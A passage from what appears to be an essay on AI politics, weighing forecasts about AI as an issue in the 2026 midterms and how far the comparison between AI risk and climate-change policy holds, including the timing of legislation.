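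A more modest forecast has held up better. Before the midterms, Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group expected AI to be "background music" that made voters more anxious about the economy, according to GZERO Media. That describes the campaign fairly well, except for the fights over data centers.

### Forecasts from climate change

Dahlgren compares AI risk with climate change in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, arguing that the public has heard the alarm about both and that the main thing missing is political will. This may be too confident about the technical side of AI safety. Engineers know how to generate electricity without burning coal, but nobody can yet prove that a very capable AI system is safe.

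Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* presents the comparison between AI and climate change as encouraging. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and reached the Paris Agreement in 2015, and solar power is now cheaper than coal, but that progress took decades. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career on climate, accepts the comparison but warns that some AI risks may develop much faster.

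Climate change is the better parallel for how AI policy works. Emissions continue if government does nothing, as AI development does, and private companies profit from the delay. Climate also shows that a dispute over evidence can divide the parties without a moral question like the status of the embryo. The parallel is weaker for company behaviour, because some AI developers are spending money to get stronger safeguards, and for voters, because most Republicans already agree that AI is risky.

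In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advises people who want AI legislation to prepare for the months after the 2026 midterms and pass something before the presidential primaries end the opportunity. This assumes that enough politicians would rather have a law than an issue to campaign on. In 2009, Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and could have written their stem cell policy into law, but they settled for an executive order.
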